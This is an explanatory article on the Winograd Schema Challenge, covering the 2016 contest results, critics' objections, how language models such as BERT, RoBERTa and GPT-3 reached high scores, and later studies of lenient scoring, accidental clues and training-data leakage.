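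The contest's scoring was simpler than Levesque's rule from 2013. On the contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, the organisers told entrants that they would mark an omitted answer as wrong, "so it always pays to guess". They also offered smaller prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500 to the top three programs that scored over 65% in the first round.

The contest took place on July 11, 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York. Unexpected punctuation in the input file caused trouble for all three systems entered by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, so the organisers scored them again on a corrected file. The results out of 60 were as follows:

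| Entrant | Correct at first | Correct after rescoring | Final percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, system 2 | 29 | 35 | 58.3% |
| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 | 35 | 58.3% |
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 | 29 | 48.3% |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 | not affected | 48.3% |
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 | not affected | 45.0% |
| Denis Robert | 19 | not affected | 31.7% |

The best score usually quoted, 58%, is therefore a corrected one. On the original file, nobody scored above 48.3%. As the table shows, Liu's team entered three systems, which is why the organisers count four contestants on their web page of schemas while Davis and colleagues count six systems.

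Random guessing would have scored less than 50% on average, since some questions had more than two possible answers. Of the 108 problems that the organisers tested on people, 74 had two possible answers, 27 had three, and seven had four or five. Guessing would get an average of 47.6 of them right, or 44%. Ortiz gave the same percentage for the 60 contest questions in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, though the exact figure for those questions may be slightly different.

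If guessing gets 44% right on average, a single guesser would get 35 or more right about 2% of the time, and the best of six guessers would do so about 10% of the time. Liu's result is some evidence of a real ability, but not strong evidence, and this is the kind of case that worried Trichelair and colleagues. Liu's best systems clearly fell short of the 90% needed to win, since they got 35 right and a winner needed at least 54.

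Liu's systems were neural networks that also used pairs of causes and effects extracted from a large body of text, such as robbing someone and being arrested. Most of the other entrants had written the knowledge needed for the published examples into their programs. Kocijan and colleagues were not surprised that these programs did no better than chance on new examples.

Nobody qualified for the second and final round, so the organisers never held it, awarded no prizes, and never tested a program on the 60 schemas they had prepared for it. They announced another contest for February 2018, at a conference in New Orleans. Boguslavsky, Frolova and colleagues (2019) report in *Knowledge-Based Approach to Winograd Schema Challenge* that it did not take place because too few people wanted to enter. Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship and the $25,000 prize.

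## What a pass was expected to show, and what happened

The designers of the challenge expected a program to need a great deal of knowledge to pass. In 2012 Levesque and colleagues listed some of the subjects, including space, time, physical reasoning, emotions and social conventions. They thought the most promising approach was one that John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had proposed in 1959. A programmer would write the knowledge down in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They admitted that this approach still faced "tremendous scientific hurdles", and hoped the challenge would encourage people to work on them.

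The rules allowed any method. If statistics from large bodies of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. These statements are hard to reconcile in practice because the test records only answers.

Some of the schemas show why passing seemed to require knowledge. In one, Alice tries frantically to stop her daughter from "chatting" or "barking" at a party, and people wonder why "she" is behaving so strangely. "She" is the daughter if the word is "barking" and Alice if it is "chatting". According to Kocijan and colleagues, working this out requires something like the rule that people should not normally stop others from doing harmless things. Another schema, about whether a sack of potatoes is above or below a bag of flour, requires knowing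 which one has to be moved first. The designers believed that a system able to reason with such varied knowledge would also know much else and could learn more.

### The XYZZY material

In his 2013 lecture, Levesque used a thought experiment to show how people depend on knowledge. He took the schema about the large ball and the table, and replaced "steel" or "styrofoam" with an invented name, XYZZY. Readers can then only guess whether the ball or the table was made of XYZZY. He then added that XYZZY is a trademarked product, is usually white, is 98% air, and was discovered by a Swedish inventor. Only the fact about air helps, because someone who learns it can choose the table without guessing.

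All of these facts are about styrofoam. So people who answer the original question immediately must already know something like the fact about air, even if they don't notice using it.

This is good evidence about people, but it does not establish how a program would answer. A program that has processed thousands of sentences about styrofoam might have learned the same fact, or it might have found a pattern that gives the right answer without it.

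### Supporters and doubters

The proposal was well received. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote approvingly about Levesque's lecture in the New Yorker in 2013. In 2015 he helped organise a workshop called Beyond the Turing Test, where the challenge was a leading candidate to replace Turing's test. Marcus later co-wrote the 2022 retrospective that declared the challenge defeated.

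Other researchers began working on the problem almost at once. For *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns* (2012), Rahman and Ng asked 30 undergraduates to write pairs of sentences, and kept 941 pairs after other students checked them. One pair begins "Ed shouted at Tim because he" and ends either "crashed the car" or "was angry". The endings can differ by much more than a word or two, so they can contain more clues than a Winograd schema allows. Rahman and Ng called their task a "relaxed version" of the challenge because they did not require that sentences be solvable only with background knowledge.

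Their system combined eight sources of evidence. For the sentence "Lions eat zebras because they are predators", it compared the number of Google results for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators". It also used typical sequences of events that another program had extracted from text, such as someone trying to escape and then being punished. After training on 70% of the pairs, the system correctly answered 73.05% of the questions in the remaining pairs. A leading pronoun program from Stanford scored 55.1%, counting half of the questions it left unanswered as correct.

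Without the Google counts, the system's accuracy fell to 66%, the largest drop from removing any one of the eight sources. The students' sentences were clearly not Google-proof, so the result showed little about Levesque's stricter version, but it did show that a program could make considerable progress on similar questions by combining many partial clues.

Several researchers had warned that something like this might happen, and Kocijan and colleagues recorded their objections. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He also feared that the challenge would do harm by drawing clever engineers to a narrow puzzle, while the larger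 problem of understanding language was too daunting for a prize to attract anyone.

Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, made a more practical objection that April. He told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem. When Morgenstern presented the paper in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier pointed out that challenges usually get solved eventually. He asked whether the authors would be convinced that a system was intelligent if all they knew about it was that it had passed the test. At the 2015 workshop, Dan Weld argued that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test without advancing the field.

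In 2013, several people, including Charles Ortiz, who later helped organise the 2016 contest, suggested requiring programs to explain their choices as a remedy. The designers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues concede that this decision may have hastened the challenge's defeat. They add that if the designers had required explanations, "we would probably now be writing about the difficulties" of judging them.

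### How language models reached 90%

In his 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, Levesque still doubted that training on examples would be enough. He argued that a great many situations are each too rare to appear among the examples, and that people need common sense to deal with them. At the time, the best programs still scored close to chance on the published schemas.

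A simple method changed this. A researcher replaces the pronoun with each of the two parties in turn and uses a language model to calculate which version is more probable. A system of this kind reached 63.7% on WSC273 in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% early in 2019. That May, Vid Kocijan and others reported 72.5% with Google's model BERT, after training it further on sentences from Wikipedia and on Rahman and Ng's pairs. Kocijan was a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. In November, the WinoGrande paper reported 90.1% with a model called RoBERTa, trained on the paper's own large collection of questions.

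That result would have met the threshold of the 2016 contest, but it was not equivalent to winning a contest with hidden questions, because WSC273 was public. Still, a program had gone from well below human accuracy to nearly matching it in six months.

McCarthy's approach had made less progress. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program from 2019 that solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set of schemas when a person translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge. When software did the translation, the program solved fewer than half. The reasoning worked fairly well, but nobody had found a reliable way to get the right sentences and facts into the program.

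Hofstadter and Weld were right that a pass would not settle whether a machine understands, but they expected researchers to succeed with tricks for this one kind of puzzle. RoBERTa's extra training partly fits that description. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fits it less well. It scored 88.3% on WSC273 with at most a few dozen examples to show it the format, and it could also translate, summarise and answer questions. But some of the schemas had appeared in its training text, which makes the score harder to interpret.

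### The designers' verdict

Davis and Morgenstern, with Kocijan, Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz but without Levesque, published their retrospective in 2022. They concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They now thought it had been a mistake to assume that a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it to do so.

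They also gave examples of commonsense knowledge that the collection leaves out. Only one schema involves reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and none raises an ethical question such as whether to sacrifice one life to save many. The schemas hardly touch on crafts like knitting, which require knowing how stiff and flexible objects behave together. The format also excludes some ordinary pronouns, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", because the sentence never names the people who sent the speaker home.

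They also argue that knowing a large object won't fit into a smaller container is useful for understanding a film in which someone packs a box, planning how to load a van, and programming a robot. A model might handle this fact correctly when choosing between "trophy" and "suitcase" but be unable to use it for anything else. Its correct answer would then show much less than a person's.

This is a sound reason to test more than pronouns, but only experiments can establish whether a particular model's knowledge is so limited. Kocijan and colleagues supported their verdict with a list of AI failures, including nonsensical speech transcriptions, physically impossible interpretations of images, and robots with little grasp of their surroundings. Most of these failures came from systems that had never passed the Winograd test, so they cannot show that a system can pass it without common sense.

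GPT-3 is more relevant, because it did well on the schemas but also made obvious mistakes about everyday situations. For instance, it failed on a story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had used in 1972. Researchers had also collected correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas, and found that models that chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation. This is better evidence because it concerns the same questions, but it doesn't prove that the models had no relevant knowledge, since a system can use knowledge in one task and not in another. These findings also describe models from 2022 and earlier, which far more capable ones have since replaced.

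### Three explanations for the scores

The retrospective drew heavily on Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 attributed the apparent progress to overly lenient scoring, accidental clues in the questions, and large sets of practice questions from which the models had learned the necessary knowledge.

Under a stricter scoring rule, a model earns a point only when it answers both halves of a schema correctly. RoBERTa, again trained on WinoGrande, answered 89.7% of the individual questions in the published collection correctly but only 79.4% of the pairs.

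The drop is less serious than it looks, because any test-taker who makes occasional errors scores lower when both answers in a pair must be right. A person who gets 92% of single questions right, with errors scattered at random, would get about 85% of the pairs right. The model made 28 errors in 136 pairs, each in a different pair, so in those 28 pairs it gave the same answer to both questions despite the changed word. Scoring by pairs is better at exposing a program that ignores the changed word, but this model usually changed its answer when the word changed.

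The accidental clues were real, but they cannot account for most of the score. The model solved only about half as many pairs when the two parties were deleted from the sentences.

The remaining explanation is that models may have learned the necessary facts from practice questions. Elazar and colleagues quoted a WinoGrande practice question that asks which was harder, a steel property or a wooden one. A model trained on this question may learn that steel is hard and then use that to answer Levesque's question about the ball and the table. They doubted that the model would also learn anything about styrofoam. Since there are far too many everyday facts to teach this way, they argued that a fair test should use models without such practice.

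They therefore turned the question around. They replaced the pronoun with the correct party and hid the special word, so that the trophy sentence ended "because the trophy is too", followed by a blank. The model had to choose between "large" and "small". In the other version the sentence ended with the suitcase, and the answer was reversed. They tested six models without any practice questions, and the two best performed as follows on complete pairs:

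| Questions | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published schemas | 47.8% | 57.6% | 25% |
| Published schemas without the easy associations | 42.5% | 54.8% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 12.5% | 20.8% | 25% |

All the models performed at random on WinoGrande, but these two did far better than guessing on the published schemas, even after the removal of items that people had found easy to solve by association. Elazar and colleagues still concluded that all the models performed at random, because they gave more weight to WinoGrande, which contained fewer accidental clues. They acknowledged that many of its sentences are unnatural, which might have confused the models.

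The WinoGrande scores are not random either, because they are below the 25% expected from guessing. A model scores below that level when it tends to choose the same word in both versions of a pair. One possible cause is that some words are more common than others. If a model generally assigns "large" a much higher probability than "small", replacing "trophy" with "suitcase" may shift its preference in the right direction without reversing it. The model then gets no credit for the pair, even though the change affected its preference. Elazar and colleagues checked whether their format was harder than the original and found that a trained model did better with it. But training could have corrected a preference for common words, so the check does not rule out this problem in untrained models.

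Elazar and colleagues also measured how quickly models improved with practice. Most improved slowly as the number of questions grew, which suggested that practice was an inefficient way to teach common sense. ALBERT, however, improved suddenly after about 500 questions, which is too few to teach it much about the world. The researchers acknowledged that it might already have had some of the knowledge and learned from the practice how to apply it. If so, part of the high score reflects knowledge the model had gained from ordinary text, and their explanation is incomplete.

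### Reworded questions and leaked answers

If a model understands a question, it should also be able to answer a reworded version. *WinoWhat*, a 2025 study by Ine Gevers and others at the University of Antwerp, tested this with WinoGrande, whose questions have a blank where a Winograd schema has a pronoun. The researchers rewrote 1,267 questions so that the blank came at the end, and discarded 82 that were faulty. They did the same with a sample of 100 questions from Levesque's collection. Every model they tested did worse on the reworded questions in both sets, and the losses were much larger on Levesque's:

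| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Levesque's collection, original | Levesque's collection, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |

An obvious possible explanation is that the models had memorised the questions. *WinoWhat* cites earlier work that found 58.2% of the published schemas in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, and about 30% in the Pile, another such collection. The larger drop on Levesque's questions fits this explanation.

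Memorisation explains much less of the drop on WinoGrande. The researchers found only 22 of its questions in RedPajama, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. Models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest. The Pile contained none of the questions, yet a model trained on it, Pythia 12B, fell from 63% to 52%. The models also did worse on most reworded versions of WinoGrande's test questions, whose answers its creators had never published.

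The researchers took the results as a sign that tests like WinoGrande overestimate reasoning in language models. But they had changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they inserted each answer into the blank and measured the probability the model assigned to the words that followed. Those words are the same for both answers, so the comparison is fair. In the reworded questions nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the answer itself. This favors common words over rare ones whatever the sentence means, the same problem as with "large" and "small". The researchers considered their method the better measure of whether a model had worked out the reference, but acknowledged that the change in scoring might explain the drop. Separating the two effects would require rewording the questions while keeping the scoring the same.

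The models are also old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023 and OPT from 2022. The researchers scored probabilities instead of asking the models for an answer, as people do with a current chatbot. The results give reason to distrust high scores on published questions, but they are weak evidence about whether the leading models of 2026 have common sense.

Levesque's XYZZY example suggests a more direct experiment. A tester could invent a material, give a model one fact about it, and see whether the answer about the ball and the table changes when it should. No training text could contain the answer, and irrelevant facts, such as the material's colour, would show whether the model was responding to the right information. If the model had to get every version right, as Elazar and colleagues require, it would rarely pass by guessing. The experiment would test whether a model can use a fact, though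 not how many facts it has already learned.

Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of short, similar questions would be enough. They suggested having a system read a long document and answer questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken instructions. They also suggested having a person question the system interactively to test the depth of its understanding, preferably about concrete matters such as a pot knocked off a counter. The questioner could follow up a suspicious answer but would also have to judge the replies, which Levesque had designed his test to avoid.
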